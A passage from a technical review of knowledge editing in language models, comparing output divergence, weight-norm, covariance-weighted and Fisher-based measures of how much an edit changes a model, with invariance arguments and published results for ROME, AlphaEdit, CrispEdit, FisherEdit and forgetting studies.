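Even after we settle the prompts, the grain and the direction, a divergence is the same size whether a change is a consequence of the new fact or a mistake. Suppose a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.001 as the Tower's city and "Italy" a probability of 0.001 as its country, and an edit makes it practically certain of Rome. If the edit also makes it practically certain of Italy, the average divergence over the two questions, weighted equally, is 6.9 nats. If the edit leaves the country as France, the average is half that.

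This problem doesn't arise for an agent that conditions on a distribution over worlds. If every world with the Tower in Rome also has it in Italy, then learning "Rome" changes both answers at once, and the change is $\log(1/0.001)$, or 6.9 nats, whether or not we ask about the country. Averaging over separate prompts loses this connection because it adds up the changes as though each answer could vary independently.

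Editors deal with this by leaving out the prompts whose answers should change. Jeong and colleagues exclude the new answer from the comparison, because penalizing changes to the full distribution there would work against the edit. De Cao and colleagues say that a prediction should change only if one of the revised facts influences it, but in practice they approximate everything else with other examples from their data. If one of those examples tested a consequence of the edit, the constraint would push the model to keep its old answer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that benchmarks also test consequences separately from unrelated prompts. In each case, someone has already judged which facts depend on which.

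Penalising changes in outputs may also stop an edit from spreading as far as it should. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, KLOD's success on paraphrases of the edited CounterFact prompts was 47 percent, against 56 percent for LocFT-BF. The penalty does not always have this effect, since on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct KLOD did better than LocFT-BF on both paraphrases (68 percent against 55) and unrelated prompts.

One could instead compare the edited model with the original model prompted with the new fact. If the original then answers "Italy" when asked for the country, an edited model that also answers "Italy" has a divergence of zero on that question. This comes closer to conditioning and doesn't require listing the fact's consequences in advance. However, it works only as well as the original model infers those consequences, and Cohen and colleagues found that putting a new fact in the prompt can also lead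 to new wrong answers.

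## Measuring the change in a model's weights

Computing a divergence requires choosing prompts and running both models on them. The distance between two sets of weights requires neither, so it is the easiest of the three measures to compute. It is less objective than it looks, because it depends on the units in which a network stores its features, and correcting for this requires choosing reference text.

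### The plain norm

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, used weight distance as a substitute for something else. They wanted to train a model on new facts while its average loss on all its other facts rose by no more than a small amount. Checking the other facts throughout training was too expensive, so they limited how far the weights could move from their original values $\theta_0$:

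$$\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert\le\delta.$$

The idea is that the loss changes little if the weights change little. Limiting the largest change in any single weight gave more stable results than limiting the ordinary length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares). The limit $\delta$ needed careful tuning. If it was too small, the model didn't learn the new facts, and if it was too large, the model lost almost all the others.

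Zhu and colleagues also found that changing only the first or last block of a network worked better than changing all of it. This is an early sign that weight changes of the same size do different amounts of damage in different parts of a network.

### Rescaling a feature

Suppose a unit adds up two features, each multiplied by a weight. The edit prompt activates both features at 1, and the edit has to raise the unit's output by 1. The two weight changes must then add up to 1, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is (0.5, 0.5).

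Now suppose the network stores the second feature in units ten times smaller, so that its value on the prompt is 10 and its weight is a tenth of what it was. Every output is the same as before, but the changes must now satisfy $\delta_1+10\,\delta_2'=1$, and the shortest solution is (1/101, 10/101). A change in the new second weight has ten times the effect of the same change in the old one, so in the old units this solution is about (0.01, 0.99).

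| | First weight | Second weight, in old units | Effect on an input with only the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second feature rescaled | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The two networks computed the same function before the edit. After it, both give the requested output on the edit prompt but differ on everything else. Limiting the largest change to any single weight doesn't avoid this, since it gives (0.5, 0.5) in the first network and about (0.09, 0.91) in the second.

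Many current language models allow exactly this rescaling. Llama and Qwen, for example, use gated feed-forward layers, which compute

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. We can multiply the weights in $W_{\text{up}}$ that feed one neuron by 10 and divide the same neuron's weights in $W_{\text{down}}$ by 10. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ doesn't matter, because $W_{\text{up}}\,x$ doesn't pass through it. Editors usually change $W_{\text{down}}$, whose inputs are the neurons' values, so these values are the features of the example.

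The rescaling also shows how loosely distance and behaviour are connected. If a neuron has one incoming weight of 1 in $W_{\text{up}}$ and one outgoing weight of 1, rescaling by a factor of 10 changes them to 10 and 0.1. This moves the weights a distance of about 9 without changing the model's behaviour.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) challenged a popular explanation of why trained networks do well on new data. According to that explanation, training finds flat minima, which are settings of the weights where the loss stays low over a wide region around them. Dinh and colleagues proved that in simple ReLU networks, rescaling one layer and compensating in the next can make any minimum with nonzero curvature arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's outputs.

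*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that this problem arises only when people change coordinates without also changing the rule for measuring length. In the example, the old squared length was $\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2$, which is $\delta_1^2+100\,\delta_2'^2$ in the new weights. Minimising that gives (0.5, 0.5) in the old units again. This is correct, but it is the same remedy as telling an agent to count changes in whether the Louvre is in Paris, whatever language it uses. Someone has to know which units were the right ones, and that can't be learned from two networks with identical outputs.

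We could fix the units by convention, for instance by scaling each gated neuron so that its weight vectors in $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ have the same length. Networks that differ only by rescaling would then become identical, apart from signs. Training that penalises large weights already pushes these lengths towards equality, so the units in a published model may be less arbitrary than the example suggests. But some compression tools rescale neurons before rounding the weights, and making the lengths equal gives no reason to expect the resulting edit to be gentle.

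### ROME's weighting by stored keys

ROME measures the change in a weight matrix by its effect on the layer's outputs. Meng and colleagues treat $W$, the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, as a memory. The layer's neuron values form a key $k$, and the matrix returns the value $Wk$. An edit must make $W$ return a new value $v_*$ for the edited subject's key $k_*$.

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ the values they should return. Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ fits these pairs as well as any matrix can in the least-squares sense, which means that $WKK^\top=VK^\top$. If we add a change $\Delta$, the squared error is

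$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K-V\rVert^2=\lVert WK-V\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta K\rVert^2.$$

The cross term disappears because of the assumption. The best edit therefore minimises $\lVert\Delta K\rVert^2$ while satisfying $\Delta k_*=r$, where $r=v_*-Wk_*$ is the required change in the value. Write $C=KK^\top$, which records how large each neuron's values tend to be and which neurons are active together. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $\Delta C=\Lambda k_*^\top$ for some vector $\Lambda$, and the constraint determines $\Lambda$, so

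$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

We can use $\lVert\Delta K\rVert^2$ to measure the change without assuming that $W$ is a least-squares fit to a list of facts, because $\lVert\Delta K\rVert^2$ is the total squared change in the layer's outputs over some sample of text. That assumption is doubtful, since nobody trained $W$ that way.

If $C$ were the identity matrix, this would be the plain least-norm edit. Otherwise the edit relies more on features that are usually small or inactive. Suppose the two features in the example are uncorrelated, with average squares of 1 and 0.25. The edit is then (0.2, 0.8), because changing the second weight affects the model's output on other text less.

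ROME gives the same edit in any units. Let $A$ be an invertible matrix, and replace every key $k$ with $Ak$ and the matrix $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. Then $C$ becomes $ACA^\top$, and for the same target value the formula gives

$$\Delta'=\frac{r\,\big((ACA^\top)^{-1}Ak_*\big)^\top}{k_*^\top A^\top(ACA^\top)^{-1}Ak_*}=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top A^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}=\Delta A^{-1}.$$

For any input, $\Delta'(Ak)=\Delta k$, so the two edited networks behave identically. This holds when $A$ rescales single neurons, and even when it mixes neurons, which a real network wouldn't allow. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Moir* that weighting the layer's outputs against each other doesn't affect the solution, because the constraint already fixes the new value exactly.

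Several choices remain, including the layer, the target value and the key. Meng and colleagues chose the layer by disturbing the subject's representation and seeing where restoring the original activations brought back the right answer. The middle layers had the strongest effect, but they conjecture that any of these layers could store a fact equally well. For the target value, they search for a vector $v_*$ that makes the new object probable, and add a penalty on the KL divergence for prompts of the form "The Eiffel Tower is a". The method therefore already relies on an output measure with a reference prompt. They compute the key by averaging over 50 short random beginnings placed before the subject.

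The most consequential choice may be the text from which an editor computes $C$. Researchers have mostly used Wikipedia, but Kwon and colleagues found that a sample of the model's own training mixture better preserved OLMo-2's ability to solve mathematics and programming problems. After 2,000 edits with MEMIT (ROME's extension to many facts), the model solved 35 percent of a set of school mathematics problems when $C$ came from Wikipedia and 49 percent when it came from the training mixture. On a set of programming problems, the figures were 14 and 24 percent.

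Their own method needs no outside text. It gives the model one random token, lets it continue, and computes $C$ from the result. Without the random token, a chat model tends to open with phrases like "Certainly!" and produces a narrow range of text. After 20,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with AlphaEdit, another method that uses $C$, the model scored 79.9 percent on the mathematics problems when $C$ was computed from self-generated text and 10.9 percent when it was computed from Wikipedia. Both runs used the same formula on the same model, so what counts as the smallest change in weights seems to depend on the text used to compute $C$ as well as on the weights.

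### From KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

ROME is based on the outputs of a single layer, but a change in those outputs doesn't necessarily change the model's predictions. To measure the effect on predictions, we can start from the KL divergence between the old and new predictions and work out how it depends on small changes in the weights.

Write $u$ for the change in the weights and $p_u(y)$ for the probability of the next token $y$ after the change, so that $p_0$ is the original distribution. For one prompt, the divergence averaged over the old probabilities is

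$$D(u)=\sum_y p_0(y)\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p_u(y)}.$$

1. At $u=0$ the distributions are the same, so $D(0)=0$.
2. The first derivative at $u=0$ is $-\sum_y p_0(y)\,\nabla\log p_0(y)=-\sum_y\nabla p_0(y)$. Probabilities always add up to 1, so this is zero.
3. The matrix of second derivatives is $-\sum_y p_0(y)\,\nabla^2\log p_0(y)$. Since $\nabla^2\log p=\nabla^2p/p-(\nabla\log p)(\nabla\log p)^\top$, and the terms $\nabla^2p_0(y)$ also add up to zero, what is left is

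$$F=\sum_y p_0(y)\,\nabla\log p_0(y)\,\nabla\log p_0(y)^\top.$$

For small changes $u$, $D(u)\approx\tfrac12\,u^\top F u$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix. With several reference prompts, we average their Fisher matrices using the prompts' weights. Reversing the direction of the divergence gives the same matrix.

The length of a weight change measured with the Fisher matrix $F$ does not depend on the units of the weights. If we divide a weight by 10 and multiply its feature by 10, the gradient for that weight becomes ten times larger and its entry on the diagonal of $F$ becomes a hundred times larger. The same change in behaviour now needs a weight change ten times smaller, whose square is a hundred times smaller, so the product of the entry and the squared change stays the same. More generally, if $u=Ju'$ for an invertible matrix $J$, the Fisher matrix in the new coordinates is $J^\top FJ$,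 and $u'^\top(J^\top FJ)u'=u^\top Fu$. Changes that do not affect any output, such as a very small rescaling of a neuron, have a length of zero.

The full Fisher matrix is too large to use for large models. In Llama-3-8B, $W_{\text{down}}$ has about 59 million weights in each layer, so its Fisher matrix for one layer would have about 3.4 quadrillion entries. Editing methods have to approximate this matrix, and the approximation can lose the invariance.

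### Testing current methods for invariance

A good test uses changes that a real network allows, such as rescaling a single gated neuron, or rotating the whole residual stream and compensating in the weights. We derived the effect of each change on the published editing formulas ourselves, treating the target value as fixed.

| Method | Rescaling a neuron | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
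| Smallest sum of squares | changes the edit | same edit |
| ROME | same edit | same edit |
| AlphaEdit | changes the edit | same edit |
| CrispEdit | changes the edit | same edit |
| FisherEdit | same edit | changes the edit |
| Smallest change by the full Fisher matrix | same edit | same edit |

*AlphaEdit* (2024) is designed to leave a sample of stored keys completely undisturbed. It computes the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions along which the keys vary, and uses a projector $P$ to remove from the edit those with eigenvalues above 0.01. It then chooses an edit within the remaining space to fit the new facts and limit disturbance to earlier edits, with a penalty $\lambda\lVert\Delta P\rVert^2$, which is again the plain norm.

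Both the cut-off and the penalty depend on units. Suppose each of the two features in the example has an eigenvalue of 0.005 and $\lambda$ is small. Here is the edit, in the old units, after we rescale the second feature by different factors:

| Factor | Eigenvalue of the second feature | Projector | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | keeps both | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 1.4 | 0.0098 | keeps both | (0.34, 0.66) |
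| 10 | 0.5 | removes the second | (1, 0) |

As the factor grows, the penalty shifts more of the edit onto the second weight, until the eigenvalue crosses the cut-off and that weight can't change. Rotating the keys would not change the eigenvalues, but the keys are neuron values, which can be rescaled but not rotated.

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a measure of change in the model's outputs. It limits a Bregman divergence, which is the difference between a function and its straight-line approximation at the starting point. For a language model's usual loss, this is the KL divergence averaged over the old probabilities, and the Fisher matrix gives its second-order term. *CrispEdit* approximates each layer's part of that matrix by combining two much smaller matrices, a method known as K-FAC. One describes the layer's inputs, as $C$ does, and the other describes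 how sensitive the model's predictions are to the layer's outputs. For $W_{\text{down}}$ in Llama-3-8B, the two smaller matrices contain about 220 million numbers in total, compared with 3.4 quadrillion in the matrix they approximate.

K-FAC itself adjusts correctly when we rescale a neuron, but the next step does not. That step ranks directions by curvature, removes the steepest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and trains the model in the rest. Suppose the first weight has curvature 3, the second has curvature 1, and the chosen share is 70 percent. The first weight accounts for 75 percent of the total, so the method freezes it and makes the edit (0, 1). If we rescale the second feature by 10, the second weight's curvature becomes 100, so the method freezes that weight instead and makes the edit (1, 0). Measured by the Fisher matrix, this edit is three times as large as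 the first, in either set of units. Minimising the Fisher measure directly, without a cut-off, gives (0.25, 0.75) in both.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, drop the projector and change the penalty. They keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, with one entry $F_{ij}$ for each weight, and minimise

$$\lVert\Delta K_1-E\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta K_p\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{ij}F_{ij}\Delta_{ij}^2,$$

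where $K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts, $E$ the required changes in their values and $K_p$ the keys of earlier edits. Rescaling a neuron multiplies $F_{ij}$ by the square of the factor and divides $\Delta_{ij}^2$ by the same amount, so the penalty doesn't change.

Rotating a layer's outputs does change which edit has the smallest diagonal Fisher penalty, because the diagonal of the rotated matrix contains different information. Suppose a layer has two features and two outputs, and the Fisher entries are 1 and 9 for the first output's weights and 9 and 1 for the second's. To raise only the first output by 1 when both features are active, the edit with the smallest penalty changes that output's weights by 0.9 and 0.1. If we rotate the outputs by 45 degrees, all four entries become 5, so the method splits the change evenly, and after we rotate back, the weights change by 0.5 each. This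 rotation can be done in Llama, unlike a rotation of neurons.

The approximation has a second weakness. Yang, Fu and colleagues compute gradients for the correct answers to 1,000 exam questions, whereas the derivation averages over the answers the model would give. The two methods agree only to the extent that the model's probabilities match how often each answer is correct.

They also report that the highest 1 percent of Fisher entries in one layer hold 17 percent of the total in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 53 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rescaling neurons changes these shares without affecting the penalty, so part of the difference between the two models could come from how their neurons are scaled. The shares alone therefore don't establish that Qwen has a small set of especially important weights.

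### What the projection in AlphaEdit contributes

If AlphaEdit's projector removed every direction in which the sampled keys vary, an edit couldn't disturb them at all. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested this guarantee, among other claims, in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They closely reproduced the published editing scores, which already showed that the guarantee doesn't extend to neighbouring facts. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, 99 percent had succeeded, but specificity had fallen from 89 to 69 percent. Performance held up to about 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan conclude that the projection does offer protection, but only within limits.

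Yang, Fu and colleagues doubt that the projection protects much. They found that the projector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at its default setting, was almost equal to the identity matrix, which would remove nothing. Only a few dozen of some 14,000 directions exceeded the cut-off for removal. When they switched the projector off and changed nothing else, all three editing scores stayed nearly the same over most of the range of $\lambda$ they tried.

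Changing $\lambda$ had a much larger effect. At 0.00001 the weight updates grew by many orders of magnitude as edits accumulated, and performance collapsed, while at 0.001 and above the updates stayed bounded. Lowering the cut-off made the projector remove more directions, which improved specificity but sharply reduced edit success, because the removed directions also carried information that the edits needed. Yang, Fu and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's stability comes mainly from regularisation, the penalty on the size of the update. That penalty is the plain norm, which is the part of the method that most obviously depends on units.

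Their results suggest that the projector improves specificity slightly. With $\lambda=0.001$, AlphaEdit scored 74.95 percent for specificity on Llama. In a separate test with the same $\lambda$, they replaced every Fisher entry in FisherEdit with 1, which turns its objective into AlphaEdit's without the projector, and specificity was 72.22 percent. If the two runs were otherwise alike, the projector contributed almost three points, which is small compared with the effect of $\lambda$.

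This finding is compatible with a proof by Ikram and colleagues that AlphaEdit is more restrictive than their own method. The proof covers only directions in which the keys don't vary at all, whereas AlphaEdit's default cut-off also allows many in which they vary a little. Ikram and colleagues argue that a change which leaves a layer's outputs on the sample untouched can't affect the predictions, but that many changes to those outputs don't affect the predictions either, so an exact version of AlphaEdit would rule out some harmless edits. They describe the space that AlphaEdit uses in practice as a loose approximation.

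### How well the Fisher-based methods work

FisherEdit did slightly better than AlphaEdit on CounterFact after roughly 1,000 edits, applied in batches of 100. These are percentages from single runs:

| Model | Method | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| | FisherEdit | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 100.0 | 64.2 | 66.4 |
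| | FisherEdit | 99.9 | 71.1 | 66.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 75.8 | 72.8 |
| | FisherEdit | 99.4 | 79.5 | 73.3 |

A better measure of change ought to improve specificity most, but the gains in specificity are small. Even the gain on Llama mostly disappeared when Yang, Fu and colleagues shuffled the edits and repeated the comparison three times. Specificity then averaged 73.9 percent for FisherEdit and 73.8 percent for AlphaEdit, though FisherEdit kept a 2.5-point advantage in generalization. Tuning AlphaEdit's $\lambda$ also brought its average over the three scores close to FisherEdit's on Llama, at 88.5 against 88.8. The gap stayed larger on Qwen, at 77.3 against 79.2.

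The best evidence that the Fisher entries themselves matter comes from a test that set them all to 1. On Llama, this lowered specificity from 75.7 to 72.2 percent and hardly changed the other two scores. Random entries did worse on all three. On RippleEdits, FisherEdit raised Olmo's specificity from 33 to 42 percent without reducing reliability.

Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them without teacher forcing, which is more realistic. They measured side effects by testing the model's general skills. The first two rows of results give the percentage of successful edits with and without an instruction that sets up the question.

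| | Before editing | AlphaEdit | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, with instruction | 1.2 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
| Reliability, question alone | 0.3 | 50.5 | 38.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.5 | 47.4 | 69.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.3 | 32.9 | 67.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.5 | 37.5 | 76.5 |

CrispEdit preserved these skills almost completely, and its edits took about three minutes with stored curvature, compared with almost six hours for AlphaEdit. Ordinary fine-tuning, which has no projection, left the model with a score of only 18 percent on the mathematics problems. But AlphaEdit inserted more of the facts than CrispEdit when the model saw the question alone. The skill benchmarks give strong evidence that CrispEdit avoids general damage. They measure little about neighbouring facts, so they are weak evidence about whether changing the Eiffel Tower's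 location in the model also changes the Louvre's.

A smaller experiment better isolates the choice of measure. Ikram and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it further on pictures of clothing, restricting the updates to directions that should preserve the first skill. The network was small enough for them to compute exact second derivatives of the loss, and choosing directions by these gave the best trade-off between the two skills. K-FAC came close, while choosing directions by the layer's inputs alone, much as AlphaEdit does, was clearly worse.

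CrispEdit was not very sensitive to its settings either. General skills held up reasonably well when the share of curvature that it removed varied from 50 to 99 percent, and 100 reference texts were enough to preserve most of them. FisherEdit's average score stayed between 87.9 and 88.7 percent with anywhere from 50 to 2,000 exam questions. So the dependence on units and sample size may do little harm in the models that people edit. But the kind of text in the sample does matter, as the collapse in mathematics with Wikipedia showed. More encyclopaedia articles wouldn't have shown which weights the model uses for arithmetic.

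## Experiments that compare the measures

Editing methods differ in more than their measure of change, so their scores are weak evidence about which measure is best. A more direct test is to change a model in many ways, calculate every measure for each change, and see which measure best predicts the damage.

### Predicting forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, ran such a test to explain why, in their experiments, reinforcement learning did much less harm to a model's other abilities than supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers that it generates itself, while supervised fine-tuning trains it on answers from elsewhere.

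Their main comparison used a small network with two tasks. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, the network had to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. Given a picture of clothing, it had to name the type. They trained the network on both tasks, with 500 images for each, and then on digits alone, using five methods and about 500 runs per method. They recorded how far its accuracy on clothing fell, which they call forgetting.

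A quadratic curve was fitted to the results for each measure of change. $R^2$ measures how well the curve fits, as the share of the variation in forgetting that it accounts for.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence averaged over old probabilities | 0.96 |
| KL divergence averaged over new probabilities | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
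| Fisher-weighted distance between weights | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Distance between hidden activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes (L1) | 0.34 |

They also trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on new tasks, such as mathematics and tool use, and measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks. KL divergence predicted this forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

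A further experiment gives better evidence than these correlations because it deliberately changed the divergence. Suppose the network starts by splitting its probability equally among the five even digits for every picture of an even digit. Averaged over the new probabilities, the divergence from this starting output is $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, if the network learns to answer 0 every time, 0.92 nats if it learns to choose between 0 and 4 at random, and zero if it keeps the equal split. Shenfeld and colleagues used the first two labelings and also calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original output. Supervised training on those closest labels preserved the clothing task even better than reinforcement learning did.

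### Divergence on the new task

This result is surprising because the researchers measured the divergence on pictures of digits, the new task, but measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. Measuring divergence on the new task is convenient, since nobody can list everything a language model might forget.

But it isn't mathematically guaranteed to work. The network has an extra input that marks an image as a digit or as clothing, so in principle a change to its weights could ruin its answers about clothing without changing any of its answers about digits. The fit of 0.96 therefore describes how training tends to change this network.

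We do get a guarantee if we measure the divergence on whatever we want to keep. *TMS* (2026) proves that if answers to a set of prompts receive scores between 0 and 1, then

$$|\text{change in average score}|\le\mathbb{E}_x\sqrt{2\,D\big(p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)},$$

where the average is over the same prompts. If the divergence is 0.02 nats on every prompt, the average score can change by at most 20 percentage points. That is a loose limit, but it holds however the model was changed.

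The divergence on the new task is even less helpful when the task is a single fact. Let $S$ be the set of acceptable answers to a prompt and $p(S)$ their total probability before training. If training makes the model certain to give an answer in $S$, the divergence averaged over the new probabilities is the sum of two terms, as it was for conditioning. The first is $\log(1/p(S))$, and the second measures how far the relative probabilities of the answers in $S$ have moved from their old values.

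With digits, $S$ has five members and the second term can vary a lot, as the three labelings show. With "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the only acceptable answer may be "Rome". Only one distribution makes "Rome" certain, so the second term is then always zero. If "Rome" had a probability of 0.001 before the edit, every successful edit scores 6.9 nats on this prompt, whether the edited model still places the Louvre in Paris or places every museum in France in Rome.

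Averaging over the old probabilities doesn't help much. The divergence is then infinite for every edit that makes "Rome" certain. If the edits stop at 0.99, the divergence is at least 4.6 nats, and any excess depends on how each edit divides the remaining 1 percent among the other tokens. We could use that excess to check whether "Paris" is still the second most probable answer, but not to learn how the edit affects answers about the Louvre.

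The one exception is when we count each wording of a fact as a separate outcome. A model can state the same fact in many ways, so $S$ then has many members again. *MixSD* (2026) uses this by training a model on new facts in wording that the model itself finds probable. Ordinary fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B all of a set of invented facts but lowered its average score on five general benchmarks from 72.2 to 46.1 percent. With one setting of MixSD, the model learned 97 percent of the facts and scored 72.4 percent. So the divergence on the new prompts can help an editor choose the wording of an edit, even though it can't show which other facts have changed.

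### Later tests on language models

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but it found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. The researchers trained two small language models on three tasks, using reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, or supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. They estimated the divergence from 100 examples of the new task. Across all 18 combinations of model, task and method, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting.

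This figure understates the link because the divergences for one task, an arithmetic game, were far larger than those for the others. Calculating the correlation separately for each task from the published numbers gives 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90. However, these high values come largely from the reinforcement learning runs, which had the smallest divergences and the least forgetting.

The link between divergence and forgetting mostly disappears when we compare the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. In four of the six comparisons, the run with the larger divergence forgot less. For example, when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was fine-tuned on general knowledge questions, its accuracy on other tasks fell by 34.6 points in the run with a divergence of 39.3 and by 28.9 points in the run with a divergence of 48.4. This matters for editing because someone who edits a fact by fine-tuning usually has to choose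 between supervised methods.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested a case closer to editing, in which models learned new facts from documents. When synthetic news contradicted what two models already knew, the correlations between divergence and forgetting ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. With biomedical papers, they ranged from −0.55 to 0.39, and three of the four were negative. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be due to chance. These results neither support nor refute the relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues found.

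Padmanabhan and colleagues also added a penalty on KL divergence to ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the news documents lowered Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a mathematics benchmark from 49.9 to 24.5 percent without the penalty, and to 27.6 percent with it. On the 3B version, the penalty prevented almost all of the loss. If divergence on the new text alone determined forgetting, we would expect more consistent results across the two models.

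### Why the Fisher-weighted distance did poorly

The Fisher matrix gives the KL divergence for small weight changes, so it is odd that the Fisher-weighted distance had a fit of only 0.58 on the image task, while KL divergence had a fit of 0.96. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task and the divergence on inputs from the new one, but this difference should have favoured the Fisher-weighted distance, since forgetting was measured as a loss of accuracy on the old task.

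A more likely reason is that the changes were too large for the approximation. Suppose a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9999, and further training lowers the answer's log-odds by 10, from 9.2 to −0.8. The probability is now 0.31, so the network gets the answer wrong. The divergence averaged over the old probabilities is 1.16 nats, but the Fisher approximation gives

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\times10^2=0.005\text{ nats},$$

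which is more than 200 times too small. When a network is very confident, small changes to its weights hardly affect its output, and the Fisher matrix has no information about what larger changes would do. A network trained on only 500 pictures of clothing may well have been this confident about many of them. If the researchers used only the diagonal of the matrix, as is common, they also left out how changes to different weights interact.

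Picozzi tested how the approximation weakens as the change gets larger, using 11 models. He used the Fisher matrix to predict how much less disturbance a Fisher-based change to the activations would cause than an ordinary one. Over three increasing sizes of change, the measured advantage fell from 92 to 86 to 76 percent of the prediction. The approximation was still useful at these sizes, but full training on a new task can change a network much more.

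*MixSD* reports more favourable results for Fisher weighting. Across three sizes of Qwen3, with about 40 checkpoints each, forgetting had a correlation of 0.02 to 0.34 with the plain weight distance and 0.56 to 0.82 with a Fisher-weighted measure. The two studies agree better than they seem to, because an $R^2$ of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76, which is within the *MixSD* range. Fisher weighting appears to predict forgetting better than the plain distance does, but less well than the divergence itself.

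Both studies found that the plain distance is a poor predictor of forgetting. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example with a model that links images and text. Among the runs with nearly the best accuracy on a new set of images, someone who picked the one whose weights moved least would get a model that kept only 23.0 percent of an earlier ability, although another run in the group kept 86.2 percent.

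The same paper recommends ranking runs by how much their internal representations have changed, although changes in activations fit poorly on the image task. The two studies measured change differently. Shenfeld and colleagues used the distance between old and new activations, which would count a simple rotation of the activations as a large change. The CLIP study used CKA, which compares how similar different inputs are to one another before and after training, and a rotation doesn't affect those similarities. Shenfeld and colleagues also used a measure of this kind on their language models, and it clearly separated the two kinds of training. On a scale where 1 means no change, it was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. So the poor fit for activations may come partly from using a distance that depends on the choice of coordinates.

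### Edits that minimise their own score

Picozzi compared outputs and activations by testing whether texts that are similar in one model are also similar in others. He gave 200 sentence beginnings to ten models. For each model, he calculated the Fisher-Rao distance between the next-token distributions for every pair of texts and ranked the pairs from nearest to furthest. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88. When he used the angles between middle-layer activations instead, it was 0.62.

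This result supports using outputs as a common standard for different models. It is not very surprising, though, since all ten models learned to predict similar text, and good predictions of the same text have to resemble each other. We also can't infer from it which changes an editor should avoid.

His comparison of edits is more relevant. He made 30 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 by adding a vector to its activations, without changing the weights. For each edit he calculated two vectors, one with the shortest Euclidean length and one with the shortest length as measured by the Fisher matrix. He scaled both to raise the log-odds of the new answer over the old one by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. The Euclidean edits disturbed the probabilities of the other tokens 10.57 times as much as the Fisher edits on average, with a 95 percent interval from 8.52 to 13.37.

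The score in this comparison is a KL divergence, which is what the Fisher edit minimises for small changes. Let $G$ be the Fisher matrix for the activations and $q$ the gradient of the log-odds. Leaving out a small correction that keeps the calculation stable, the Fisher edit is the vector $\delta$ that minimises $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$ while $q^\top\delta$ has the required value. For small changes, no other vector can do better by this standard, and we can work out the size of its advantage in advance:

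$$\frac{\text{Euclidean disturbance}}{\text{Fisher disturbance}}=\frac{(q^\top Gq)(q^\top G^{-1}q)}{(q^\top q)^2}.$$

If two directions affect the log-odds equally but one disturbs the output 100 times as much as the other, the ratio is 25.5. A large advantage therefore shows that some directions in GPT-2's activations disturb its output much more than others, and that the approximation holds for a fairly large edit. Both facts are useful, but neither shows that the model still places the Louvre in Paris after the Fisher edit, because the score measures the effect on other tokens, not on other facts.

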